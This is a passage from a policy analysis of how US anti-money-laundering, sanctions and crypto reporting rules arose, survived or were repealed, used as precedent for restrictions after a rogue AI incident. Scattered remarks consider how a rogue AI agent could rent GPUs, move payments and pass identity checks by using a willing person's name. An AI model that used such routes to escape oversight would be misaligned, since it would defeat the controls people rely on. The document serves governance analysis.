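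Fear of looking obstructive explains much of this. Conservatives who might have fought the bill a year earlier did not want to appear to hinder the fight against terrorism, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Critics Frantically Try To Weaken Bills Aimed At Money Laundering* (2001). The Herald-Sun's *Banking Industry Wants Changes* (2001) likewise described banks as trying to amend the legislation without seeming unpatriotic. The White House, which had been unenthusiastic about new rules, now wanted them quickly.

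The attacks also involved banks directly. Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, told the September hearing that the hijackers had used checks, credit cards and wire transfers, and that there were pictures of two of them at a cash machine. Gramm had also lost his chairmanship, so he could no longer block a bill by refusing to schedule it.

The bill's opponents won some concessions. Gramm got one amendment softened and another withdrawn. The withdrawn amendment would have restricted access to US banks from countries with strict bank secrecy. The House dropped a ban on card payments to gambling websites. Industry opponents had complained that the ban would make card companies do the work of law enforcement, according to the U.S. State Department's *House Passes Anti-Money Laundering Measure 412-1* (2001). Bankers could also comment for up to six months while the Treasury wrote the detailed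 rules. The bankers' association's senior counsel said "We're fine" in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Poised to OK Money Laundering Bill*.

The citizens who had sent the FDIC so many comments were much quieter this time. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, said in the Congressional Record (2001) that people who used to want the government to leave them alone were now asking what it would do to protect them. That was one senator's impression, but the Los Angeles Times also found little public opposition.

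The House passed its money-laundering bill 412–1 on October 17, under a procedure that allowed 40 minutes of debate, as the New York Times' *House Adopts Terrorism Bill That Limits Flow Of Cash* (2001) reported. Congress then included the rules in the USA PATRIOT Act as Title III. The act passed the House 357–66 and the Senate 98–1, according to the U.S. State Department, and became law on October 26.

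### Sections 311, 326 and 352

The Congressional Research Service's *International Money Laundering Abatement and Anti-Terrorist Financing Act of 2001* summarises the more than forty sections of Title III. Three of these sections are useful models for restrictions on rogue agents.

Section 311 lets the Treasury isolate a foreign bank, a foreign country, or a type of account or transaction. For example, the Treasury could isolate a small island bank that it suspects of laundering money.

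1. It consults the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, and makes a finding that the bank is "of primary money laundering concern".

2. It can then impose special measures, for example by ordering US banks to keep extra records on the bank's transactions or find out who really owns the money. In general, an order lapses after 120 days unless the Treasury turns it into a regulation.

3. As the harshest measure, it can forbid US banks to hold correspondent accounts for the island bank. These are the accounts through which a foreign bank makes payments in dollars. The Treasury needs a final regulation to do this, much as Gramm had demanded.

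The Treasury later proposed using this section against crypto mixers, which pool payments so that they are hard to trace.

Section 326 requires financial institutions to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, as far as is reasonable and practicable. They must also keep records of the information they used and check the person's name against government lists of suspected terrorists. Congress gave the Treasury a year to write the rules, but it took longer, and banks had until October 2003 to comply.

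Section 352 of the USA PATRIOT Act requires every financial institution to run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal policies, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit, though the Treasury can exempt some kinds of firm. The requirement took effect 180 days after the act became law.

All three had earlier drafts or models:

| Section | Earlier draft or model |
|---|---|
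| 311, special measures | The failed bill of 2000; a Senate bill of February 2001 |
| 326, customer identification | A 1998 bill that passed only the House; the withdrawn 1998 rule |
| 352, compliance programmes | The rules that banks had followed since 1987 |

An even closer draft of section 326 appeared in the October 2001 House bill. Section 123 of that bill, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 107-250*, already contained the three duties to verify, record and check against lists.

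Section 326 of Title III revived the withdrawn rule's identity check, but it did not make banks ask every customer where their money came from or build a profile of normal transactions. (The Treasury brought back a version of the profile in 2016.) *The Undue Burdens of the Bank Secrecy Act*, a critical article in the Federalist Society's review, therefore exaggerates when it calls Title III a "wholesale importation" of the rule. Still, the identity check became law 31 months after regulators withdrew the original proposal, which had drawn a quarter of a million comments.

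### Costs and results

Title III of the USA PATRIOT Act made brokers, insurers and money transmitters take on many duties that had mainly applied to banks. Compliance costs are proportionally higher for small banks. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 11 banks and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest.

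There is little evidence on how effective the expanded surveillance has been. Banks filed about 130,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2001, while financial firms of all kinds filed more than four million in 2023. More reports do not necessarily help investigators. In October 2001 the Treasury's enforcement chief, Jimmy Gurulé, complained that many of the 13 million cash reports it received each year were unneeded and hindered investigations. But the 2020 review found that over 70% of staff surveyed at six federal law-enforcement agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations. This shows that the reports are useful to investigators, but not how much crime they prevent.

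The identity checks required by Section 326 would probably not have stopped the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission found that they had opened US bank accounts in their own names, with passports and other identity documents. These checks catch people who lie about who they are or whose names are already on a watchlist. A rogue agent could pass them by using the name of a willing person who is not on a watchlist.

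### The retreat of 2026

The Trump administration has been loosening these rules, mostly the newer ones. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who their beneficial owners were, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted all US companies, an estimated 33 million, and said it would delete what exempt US persons had already submitted. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the US still have to report. PwC's *Treasury stablecoin proposal and FinCEN beneficial ownership rule* (2026) notes that the statute remains in force, so a later administration could restore the requirement.

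Banks must still ask business customers who owns them. They also had to repeat the check whenever an existing customer opened another account, until FinCEN relaxed this requirement in February 2026, according to *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a list kept by NASCUS, an association of state credit-union regulators. On November 19, FinCEN proposed a rule that would end the repeat checks. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) cites FinCEN's estimate that businesses open about 5.46 million accounts a year. If each check took 20 minutes, checking ownership for every account would take about 1.8 million hours a year.

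The reporting thresholds may rise too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that his department was considering higher thresholds for cash and suspicious-activity reports, and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). In November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a six-year-old plan to make banks keep records of some cross-border transfers of $250 or more, which leaves the threshold at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

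The core of Title III remains in force. Banks still identify customers and run compliance programmes, and in July 2026 regulators proposed customer-identification rules for stablecoin issuers. One likely reason is that banks built their systems long ago and have staff to run them. The ownership register was a much easier target because it put a new duty on millions of small businesses that had no compliance department.

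### What a rogue AI incident would share with 2001

The attacks killed almost 3,000 people, while the AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody. The response in Congress so far looks more like 2000, when a popular bill cleared a committee but went no further. Unless an incident causes deaths, or at least damage that ordinary people feel, opponents could probably keep blocking bills without much political backlash.

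The attackers in 2001 were also foreign, and much of Title III of the Patriot Act burdens foreign banks, which have no representation in Congress. An incident caused by a Chinese open-weight model might provide a foreign enemy, even if nobody in China had intended it, but one caused by an American company's model would not.

AI also has draft rules and supervised industries, but the drafts cover different restrictions from the ones that supervised industries would carry out. For compute rental, there is a draft in the Commerce Department's 2024 identity rule, but the smaller GPU hosts have never dealt with anything like a bank examiner. For agent payments, banks and crypto exchanges already have compliance officers, but nobody has introduced a bill. Restrictions on open weights have the least to build on. The FRONTIER Act would cover some releases, but the websites that host models have not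 traditionally checked users or reported on them.

Even with all four conditions in place, the new rules took effect slowly. President Bush used existing powers to freeze the assets of 27 groups and individuals within two weeks of the attacks, but the new identity checks took two years to reach every bank.

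## How did ransomware lead to sanctions on crypto services, and which survived?

Freezing assets was the fastest part of the financial response to September 11, and twenty years later it became the Treasury's main tool against ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, nearly always in crypto. The criminals then need a service to turn the crypto into ordinary money or hide where it came from, and the Treasury targeted those services with sanctions.

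### From Colonial Pipeline to Suex

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its pipeline, which carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel, because a criminal group called DarkSide had infected its business computers with ransomware. Filling stations ran dry in several states. The company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. A month later the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of them, or 85%, but they were worth only about half of the original ransom because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

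Nobody died, but the damage affected ordinary people. The government first used powers it already had. Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration, which also oversees pipeline security, ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. Congress did not pass a wider reporting law until March 2022.

The Treasury imposed sanctions on Suex, a crypto exchange registered in the Czech Republic, on September 21, 2021, 137 days after the attack. Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo told reporters that Suex had handled proceeds from at least eight types of ransomware and that it was the first crypto exchange to face such sanctions, according to Fortune (2021). FX News Group's *US Treasury takes action against virtual currency exchange SUEX* reported that over 40% of Suex's known transaction history involved illicit actors.

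The legal basis was Executive Order 13694, which President Obama had signed in April 2015. Eight days before the attack, a task force convened by the Institute for Security and Technology had already published 48 recommendations on ransomware, including stricter enforcement of know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering rules at crypto exchanges. Most of the 137 days probably went on building a case against one particular company, Suex, which had few supporters in Washington.

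### How a listing works

1. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.

2. The president signs an order describing the conduct to punish. The 2015 order covers serious cyberattacks and anyone who materially supports them.

3. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides that a person or company fits the description and adds it to a public list, often with its crypto addresses. It needs no judge's approval and gives no warning.

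4. The listing blocks all the target's property under US jurisdiction, and Americans generally may not deal with it, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Robust Actions to Counter Ransomware* (2021) explained in the case of Suex.

5. The target can ask to come off the list, and other people can apply for a licence, for example to recover their own money. Both can also sue.

If an American exchange holds $200,000 for a foreign company when the US adds that company to its sanctions list, the exchange has to freeze the money that day. Banks and exchanges in other countries will often drop the company too, because they don't want trouble with the US. A company whose business is moving money may not survive this.

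### The mixers

| Service | Listed | Event that preceded it | Days between | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender.io | May 6, 2022 | Theft linked to the game Axie Infinity, March 23, 2022 | 44 | 13694 |
| Tornado Cash | August 8, 2022 | The same theft | 138 | 13694, and later 13722 on North Korea |
| Sinbad.io | November 29, 2023 | Theft from users of Atomic Wallet, June 3, 2023 | 179 | 13694 |

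The intervals are rough because the Treasury also based each service's sanctions on other crimes. They still show that OFAC can act in weeks or months when it has the authority.

By 2022, theft by the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea, had replaced ransomware as the main trigger for sanctions on crypto services. Lazarus took almost $620 million in the Axie theft, and the mixer Blender processed over $20.5 million of it, or about 3%, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Issues First-Ever Sanctions on a Virtual Currency Mixer* (2022). The law firm Mayer Brown's *OFAC Imposes First-Ever Sanctions Against Virtual Currency Mixer* (2022) still placed the Blender listing in the series of actions against ransomware money. Officials first used sanctions on crypto firms after a criminal attack on a pipeline, and within eight months they were using them in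 a campaign against a hostile state.

### A program that nobody can change

Blender and Sinbad had operators who took in customers' coins and sent out different ones. Tornado Cash worked mostly without such operators, through a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain (the public ledger that records crypto transfers). Anyone can run them by sending a transaction.

Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, describes how Tornado Cash worked. A user put 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a pool that took only deposits of that size, and received a secret key. The user could later use the key to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Anyone could see both transfers, but not which deposit matched which withdrawal. More depositors made the match harder to guess, so with a thousand depositors a random guess would be right one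 time in a thousand.

At first the developers could update the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and at least 20 contracts became immutable, so nobody could alter, remove or disable them.

OFAC listed Tornado Cash anyway, as an organisation run by the holders of a token called TORN. In November 2022 it replaced its August listing with one that included 53 Ethereum addresses. Many companies complied at once. Circle froze the USDC in listed addresses, and the code-sharing site GitHub temporarily took the project down. The pools kept running, and even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

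Sanctioning a company works because the company needs other people's services and its managers can decide to comply. An immutable program has no bank account or managers, so the burden falls on its users, some of whom had legitimate reasons for privacy. Tyler Almeida, one of the plaintiffs, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

### The Fifth Circuit's reasoning

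Almeida and five other users sued with money from Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, according to teiss' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. They lost at first. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), upheld the listing. On November 26, 2024, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, known as the Fifth Circuit, reversed that judgment. Willett's opinion goes through these steps:

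1. IEEPA allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If the immutable contracts are not property, the listing fails, and the court need not decide anything else.

2. Judges must decide for themselves what "property" means. The district court had given extra weight to OFAC's definition, but in June 2024 the Supreme Court had told courts to stop deferring to agencies in this way, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*.

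3. In ordinary English, and in dictionaries from around 1977, property is something that a person can own. Owners can normally keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, so nobody owns them.

4. OFAC's definition includes "contracts of any nature", but a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools deals only with software. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

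5. The definition also includes services. The court held that the pools are tools that people use to provide a service, because no human effort goes into running them.

6. The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. But people can own patents, and the fees in question came from optional contracts that were still changeable. The Treasury had not shown that any foreigner collected those fees.

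The court's argument about ownership is hard to answer, but its argument about services is weaker, since an automatic car wash surely provides a service even with no staff present. The ruling also gives developers an odd incentive to give up the keys that control a program, because doing so can put it beyond this sanctions power. Willett accepted that the result had real-world downsides and said that updating the 1977 law was up to Congress.

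The ruling left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the court's reasoning would probably not protect the many decentralised services that keep some control over their software.

A rogue agent would raise a different difficulty, because IEEPA requires a foreign country or national to have an interest in the sanctioned property. Somebody can own the coins in the agent's wallet, but there may be no foreign interest in them if an American company's model earned them by itself. The Treasury might find it easier to sanction a foreign company that knowingly served the agent.

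### The delisting of Tornado Cash

The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, almost four months after the ruling, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the district court. The department cited "novel legal and policy issues" and said it had used its discretion, according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025).

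Treasury lifted more of the Tornado Cash sanctions than it had to, since the appeals court had ruled only on the immutable contracts. Axios' *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025) noted that crypto advocates had long argued that sanctions on software no one controls set a dangerous precedent. By March 2025, the administration was friendly to the crypto industry.

An agency can reverse a discretionary delisting. In April the district judge made that harder by ruling the original listing unlawful and forbidding the government to enforce it, as MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reported. The other mixers got no such relief. Blender, Sinbad and one of Tornado Cash's founders were still on the list in late March, a week after the delisting, according to Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025), in *A Whirlwind of Change*.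 (Prosecutors also charged the developers, a separate matter.)

The Treasury kept Tornado Cash on its sanctions list for 31 months, a long time for a measure without a sound legal basis. A government worried about a rogue agent might be satisfied with a much shorter restriction.

### The proposal on mixing

In October 2023 FinCEN proposed a measure that did not depend on property ownership. *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) relied on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act and would have declared mixing with a foreign connection to be a class of transactions "of primary money laundering concern". Mixing would have stayed legal, but American financial firms would have had to keep records of it and report it.

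For example, suppose a customer of an American exchange deposits $50 in crypto that seems to have come through a foreign mixer. The exchange would have had 30 days to report the customer's name, date of birth and address, along with the wallet addresses and transaction details. There was no minimum amount. The definition of mixing was broad enough to include using an address only once, which many ordinary bitcoin wallets do by default.

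Officials presented FinCEN's proposed rule on cryptocurrency mixing partly as a response to ransomware. They announced it twelve days after Hamas attacked Israel, so they also described it as a measure against terrorist financing. Comments were due by January 22, 2024, according to Regulatory Report's *Comments due Jan. 22 on FinCEN's 'CVC mixing' proposed rule* (2023). The Biden administration left office almost a year later without finishing the rule.

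On October 5, 2026, FinCEN withdrew its proposed rule on crypto mixers, which was built to fight ransomware (Pape, 2026), along with an older proposal on self-hosted wallets (FinCEN, 2026). The agency said that it had considered the comments and was acting "as part of the Trump Administration's deregulatory agenda" and to make crypto rules fit for purpose. This is a reason to have fewer rules, and it does not depend on mixers having become safer.

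The timing of FinCEN's action counts against the expectation that AI incidents will produce payment rules. FinCEN acted eleven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and six days after AI companies signed the White House Accord.

### What happened to ransoms and mixers

The company Chainalysis, which traces crypto payments, publishes the most widely used estimates of ransom revenue. These are its figures as later revised:

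| Year | Ransom payments |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million |
| 2022 | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million |

Ransomware revenue fell sharply in the year after the Suex listing and then more than doubled, so a lasting effect of sanctions is hard to see. The war in Ukraine disrupted some gangs in 2022, and police seized the servers of LockBit, one of the largest, in February 2024. Victims have also become less willing to pay. Any of these could explain the declines just as well as sanctions.

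The estimates are also minimums. Chainalysis can count only payments to addresses it has linked to ransomware, and it links more addresses later. Its first figure for 2022 was $457 million, which it later raised by 24%. FinCEN's count, based on reports from American financial firms, was $1.1 billion for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. It covers a different set of payments but shows a similar drop to Chainalysis's estimates between those years.

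The evidence on mixers is stronger. Before the sanctions, the share of North Korea's stolen crypto that went through mixers rose from 21% in 2019 to over 65% in 2021, according to figures in Willett's opinion. Chainalysis found that deposits into Tornado Cash fell 68% in the 30 days after it was sanctioned, and that criminals' transfers to all mixers fell from about $1 billion in 2022 to $504 million in 2023. Some criminals switched to other methods, such as moving money between blockchains.

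Roughly $7 billion had passed through Tornado Cash, including legal money. Elliptic, a competitor of Chainalysis, estimated that about $1.5 billion of it was criminal. teiss overstated the laundering when it reported that the service had helped hackers launder more than $7 billion.

### Which measures lasted

FinCEN has used section 311 differently against Huione Group, a Cambodian financial group that it accused of laundering money for North Korean hackers and online scammers. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025) finalized the measure in October 2025, under the same administration that later dropped the mixing rule. In June 2026, its *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) proposed extending the measure to successor companies.

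| Measure | Target | Adopted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing of Suex | A foreign exchange | September 2021 | Not known to have been lifted |
| Listing of Blender.io | A mixer with operators | May 2022 | In force in March 2025 |
| Listing of Tornado Cash | An organisation and its programs, some of them immutable | August 2022 | Struck down as to the immutable programs, November 2024; lifted entirely, March 2025 |
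| Listing of Sinbad.io | A mixer with operators | November 2023 | In force in March 2025 |
| FinCEN rule on mixing | A class of transactions | Never | Withdrawn, October 2026 |
| FinCEN measure on Huione | A foreign financial group | October 2025 | In force in June 2026 |

The measures that lasted targeted businesses that someone operated. Such businesses clearly have property to block, and few Americans defend a foreign business accused of serving criminals. Tornado Cash, by contrast, had American users who could sue and an American company willing to pay for the lawsuit. The mixing rule would have imposed a new duty on every American exchange.

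The comparison is imperfect because the mixing rule was also the only measure in the table that never took effect, and a new administration can drop an unfinished proposal without repealing anything. If Biden's officials had finalized the rule in 2024, it might well have lasted longer, as the bank rules of 2001 did.

After a rogue AI incident, sanctioning a foreign GPU host or payment service that kept serving the agent after a warning would most closely resemble the measures that lasted. OFAC could probably do that within a few months, without Congress. Its legal case would be much weaker if it sanctioned the agent's own software, and it would need a different kind of rule to make every American host or exchange look for agents among its customers.

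## How did the crypto industry limit reporting rules?

The crypto industry has spent years fighting reporting rules for all American exchanges and for the software people use instead of an exchange. It partly failed, since exchanges now report their customers' sales to the IRS. But Congress repealed a final tax rule for decentralised services, and FinCEN dropped two proposals on crypto payments.

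### Who counts as a broker?

American stockbrokers send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a form when a customer sells shares. The IRS wants a similar form for crypto sales. Without one, if someone buys a coin for $1,000 and sells it for $5,000, the IRS mostly relies on the seller to report the $4,000 gain.

The infrastructure law of November 2021 extended this duty to crypto to help pay for the law's spending. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected the change to raise about $28 billion over ten years. The law's definition of a broker included anyone paid to regularly provide "any service effectuating transfers of digital assets on behalf of another person". This clearly covers exchanges. It arguably also covers miners, who run computers that add transactions to a blockchain, and programmers who write wallet software, though neither group normally knows users' names.

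Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Cynthia Lummis and Pat Toomey, both Republicans, proposed an amendment to exclude such people. The White House preferred a narrower exclusion. The two sides agreed on a compromise on August 9, 2021, but by then they needed the consent of every senator to add it to the bill. Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican, refused because the Senate would not take up his amendment to add $50 billion in military spending. The Senate passed the bill the next day, 69–30, with the broad definition unchanged.

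So the industry lost this round over something that had nothing to do with crypto.

### The rule for decentralised finance

In decentralised finance (DeFi), people trade through smart contracts and keep their coins in their own wallets. Most reach the contracts through a website or app called a front end.

The Treasury wrote separate rules for exchanges and for DeFi. It finished the first in mid-2024, and exchanges have had to report sales made since January 1, 2025. It issued the DeFi rule on December 27, 2024, three and a half weeks before President Biden left office. By then it had excluded miners and many wallet makers. The rule treated the operators of trading front ends as brokers, who would have had to collect customers' names and tax numbers and report sales from 2027. The Treasury estimated that 650 to 875 such operators served up to 2.6 million customers.

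Three industry groups sued the same day in a federal court in Texas. Appeals from that court go to the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the sanctions on Tornado Cash's immutable contracts a month earlier.

Congress acted before the judges did. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majority, and senators cannot filibuster the vote.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Result |
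|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Senate passes Ted Cruz's resolution | 70–27 |
| March 11 | House passes its own version | 292–132 |
| March 26 | Senate passes the House version | 70–28 |
| April 10 | President Trump signs it | Rule repealed |

The Senate voted twice because the Constitution requires revenue measures to start in the House. Seventy-six House Democrats and at least 17 members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for repeal. Supporters had 70 Senate votes, so they could have overcome a filibuster anyway, but the Act still gave them a quick route to the floor. It also forbids the IRS to issue substantially the same rule again unless Congress passes a new law.

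The exchange rule was probably too old for this procedure by 2025, so the Treasury's decision to finish it first may have saved it. Its opponents also drew less sympathy, since exchanges already knew who their customers were.

### The wallet proposal

The Treasury announced the wallet proposal on December 18, 2020, a month before the end of the first Trump administration. FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) covered transfers between customers of banks or exchanges and either self-hosted wallets or wallets held at unregulated firms in Burma, Iran and North Korea.

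For transfers above $3,000, the bank or exchange would have had to verify its customer's identity and keep a record that included the other party's name and physical address. If a customer's transfers of this kind totaled more than $10,000 within 24 hours, it would also have had to send FinCEN a report. Someone who moved $6,000 to a private wallet in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon would have triggered a report. Splitting up transfers to avoid one would have been illegal, as it is with cash.

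FinCEN allowed 15 days for comments on the rule. It argued that ransomware and other threats to national security required speed, that it had already consulted the industry, and that a long delay would give criminals time to move their coins out of exchanges. It also claimed that it had no legal duty to ask for comments, because the rule involved foreign affairs. A government in a hurry after an AI incident would probably make similar arguments.

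The short comment deadline helped the rule's opponents. It gave the public only eight business days over the Christmas holidays, although 60 days is normal for a significant rule, according to The Block's *As FinCEN's comment window on crypto wallet rule comes to a close* (2021). Coinbase told FinCEN that "there is no emergency". Eight House members, four from each party, asked for more time. Their letter criticised only the timetable, so members could sign it without defending anonymous crypto transfers.

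FinCEN had received 7,506 comments by January 7. On January 15 it reopened the comment period, allowing 15 more days for comments on the reports and 45 for comments on the records and counterparty details. The reopening notice, FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2021), still called the proposal a "vital loophole-closing measure" and said that the basic reporting duty could take effect 30 days after a final rule. On January 26, after the Biden administration took over, FinCEN extended both deadlines to March 29. CoinDesk's *FinCEN Further Extends Comment Period for Controversial Crypto Rules* (2021) called the extension a victory for the industry. The Biden administration never finished the rule.

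### Why was it withdrawn twice?

Sources disagree on when the wallet proposal ended. CryptoSlate's *FinCEN CVC/LTDA Transaction Reporting NPRM* (2026) gives April 12, 2024. Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets*, a law firm's note, gives August 19, 2024. FinCEN announced the withdrawal on October 5, 2026.

The earlier dates come from the Treasury's regulatory agenda, a twice-yearly list of the rules it is working on or has finished with. The 2024 agenda listed the wallet proposal as a completed action, withdrawn on April 12. The agenda appeared in the Federal Register in August, and the crypto press then reported the withdrawal as news. In October 2026 FinCEN published a notice specifically about the proposal, signed by its deputy director.

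The 2024 agenda entry recorded the agency's plans, and the agency could have put the proposal back on the list later. The 2026 notice formally closed the proposal. Neither changed what exchanges had to do, because the proposal had never been in force. The Digital Chamber, a trade group, had already claimed after the 2024 entry that it "played a key role" in the withdrawal.

The first Trump administration proposed the wallet rule, and the second withdrew it. In between, the industry's standing with the president had changed much more than the arguments about the rule had.

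### Records of $250 transfers

A month later FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped the oldest of these proposals, the October 2020 plan to lower the threshold for cross-border payment records from $3,000 to $250. FinCEN had proposed the same cut for its "travel rule", which requires financial firms to pass the sender's details along with a payment. The proposal would have made clear that both requirements apply to crypto.

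The agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters, according to EconoTimes. Some commenters worried about small banks and about migrants sending money home. Others said inflation was a reason to raise the $3,000 limit, which dates from 1995 and would be well over $6,000 in today's money. The agencies said they withdrew the proposal because of the time that had passed and changes in crypto markets and the law. They would have to start a new consultation to revive it.

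On the same day, FinCEN cut the crypto exchange MEXC off from the US financial system, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026). As with sanctions, the administration was still willing to act against a particular exchange while dropping duties that applied to everyone.

The $250 threshold is the only one of these that might have caught a small rogue agent, because a week's GPU rental can cost slightly more than $250 but far less than the limits in the wallet proposal. The agent's payment would still have had to pass through a bank or exchange to be caught.

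### Can software comply?

Mass comments mostly delayed the rules. The industry's main substantive argument was that nobody could comply. The Digital Chamber called the wallet proposal's reporting requirements "technically impossible in most cases", because a blockchain address has no name attached to it.

The Digital Chamber's objection is partly right. A Coinbase customer who sends $4,000 to her sister's wallet can enter her sister's name and address, but if she sends it to a smart contract, there may be no person to name. The Digital Chamber also describes the wallet's owner as collecting and reporting the information, although the proposal gave that duty to banks and exchanges. Exempting smart contracts would have removed the strongest part of the objection, but it would also have given criminals an easy way to avoid the rule.

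The DeFi tax rule is a harder case. Front-end operators could have complied by changing their websites to ask for users' names, but users could have avoided this by using the smart contracts directly or going to a foreign site. The rule might have burdened American operators while producing less information than the Treasury hoped.

Litigation mattered mainly as a threat. In January 2021, industry lawyers suggested that the 15-day comment period broke federal rulemaking law, and the investment firm a16z argued that the wallet proposal also violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. No court ruled on either argument, because FinCEN never issued a final rule, but the threat still gave officials a good reason to extend the comment deadline.

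### Fairshake

Fairshake is a political fund financed mainly by Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Together with two affiliated funds, it spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. It supported 58 congressional candidates from both parties, and 53 of them won.

That record overstates the fund's influence, because many of the 58 were safe anyway. Its biggest target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the industry's main critics. The fund spent about $40 million against him and he lost narrowly, but Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might well have lost without that spending. The advertisements rarely mentioned crypto.

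The money probably mattered more for what other politicians concluded from it. A Democrat who voted to repeal an obscure tax rule would lose almost no support at home, while one who opposed repeal might face a few million dollars of hostile advertising. But Fairshake can't explain all of the industry's success, because it did not exist until 2023, two years after the industry stalled the wallet proposal and found bipartisan sponsors for its Senate amendment.

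### The case for the rules

Third-party reporting works well for taxes. The IRS estimates that Americans misreport about 6% of income when someone else reports most of it to the government, and about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. Opponents of the DeFi repeal, led in the House by the Texas Democrat Lloyd Doggett, said it would help tax evaders. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the repeal would cost the government $3.9 billion over ten years. That is about a seventh of what the whole broker provision was expected to raise, so the repeal freed the industry from the smaller part of the provision, measured by revenue.

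Banks have long asked for the same rules for the same activity, and FinCEN said many commenters agreed with this principle. The wallet proposal would have extended something like banks' cash reports to crypto. But a government can also equalize the rules by loosening them for banks, which is roughly what the Treasury has been doing in 2026.

FinCEN's evidence of crime was mixed. It had seen at least 17 transactions above $10,000 between American financial firms and wallets of the North Korean Lazarus Group in 2017 and 2018, which was real but limited evidence. It also calculated that the $119 billion of crypto activity in suspicious-activity reports received in 2019 equaled 11.9% of the market. That percentage is close to meaningless because, according to a footnote, a significant majority of the $119 billion involved activity from before 2019.

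### How much did delay achieve?

| Rule | Proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border records | October 2020 | Withdrawn, November 2026 |
| Self-hosted wallets | December 2020 | Withdrawn, October 2026 |
| Tax reporting by exchanges | August 2023 | In force for sales since January 2025 |
| Tax reporting by DeFi front ends | August 2023 | Final in December 2024; repealed, April 2025 |

Delay kept the wallet proposal from taking effect for almost six years, even though the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack came 39 days after the comment period closed on March 29, 2021. FinCEN already had a finished draft that cited ransomware as a reason for urgency, and Congress had strengthened FinCEN's legal authority in January. FinCEN still did not issue the rule, and the Treasury sanctioned the crypto exchange Suex instead. A ready draft and a relevant incident were not enough, which should lower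 expectations for AI rules that have only those two advantages.

Delay alone would still have been risky, because any Treasury secretary between 2021 and 2024 could have revived the wallet proposal, and the exchanges' tax duty did arrive, about two years late. The industry needed the delay to last until a friendly administration took office. Even that administration kept exchanges' identity checks, suspicious-activity reports and sanctions screening, as Daodu (2026) pointed out in *Treasury Just Chose Crypto Privacy Over Surveillance*. It also proposed anti-money-laundering duties for stablecoin issuers in April 2026, with a final rule due to take effect by January 18, 2027, according to BDO (2026).

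### What AI and cloud companies could copy

Open-weight developers are best placed to use the crypto industry's methods. They have many users who could send comments, and they can truthfully say they don't know who is running a downloaded model. Large cloud companies already bill their customers, so they have a weaker case that compliance is impossible. They could instead argue about cost and foreign competition, or ask for more time, which is the request politicians find easiest to support.

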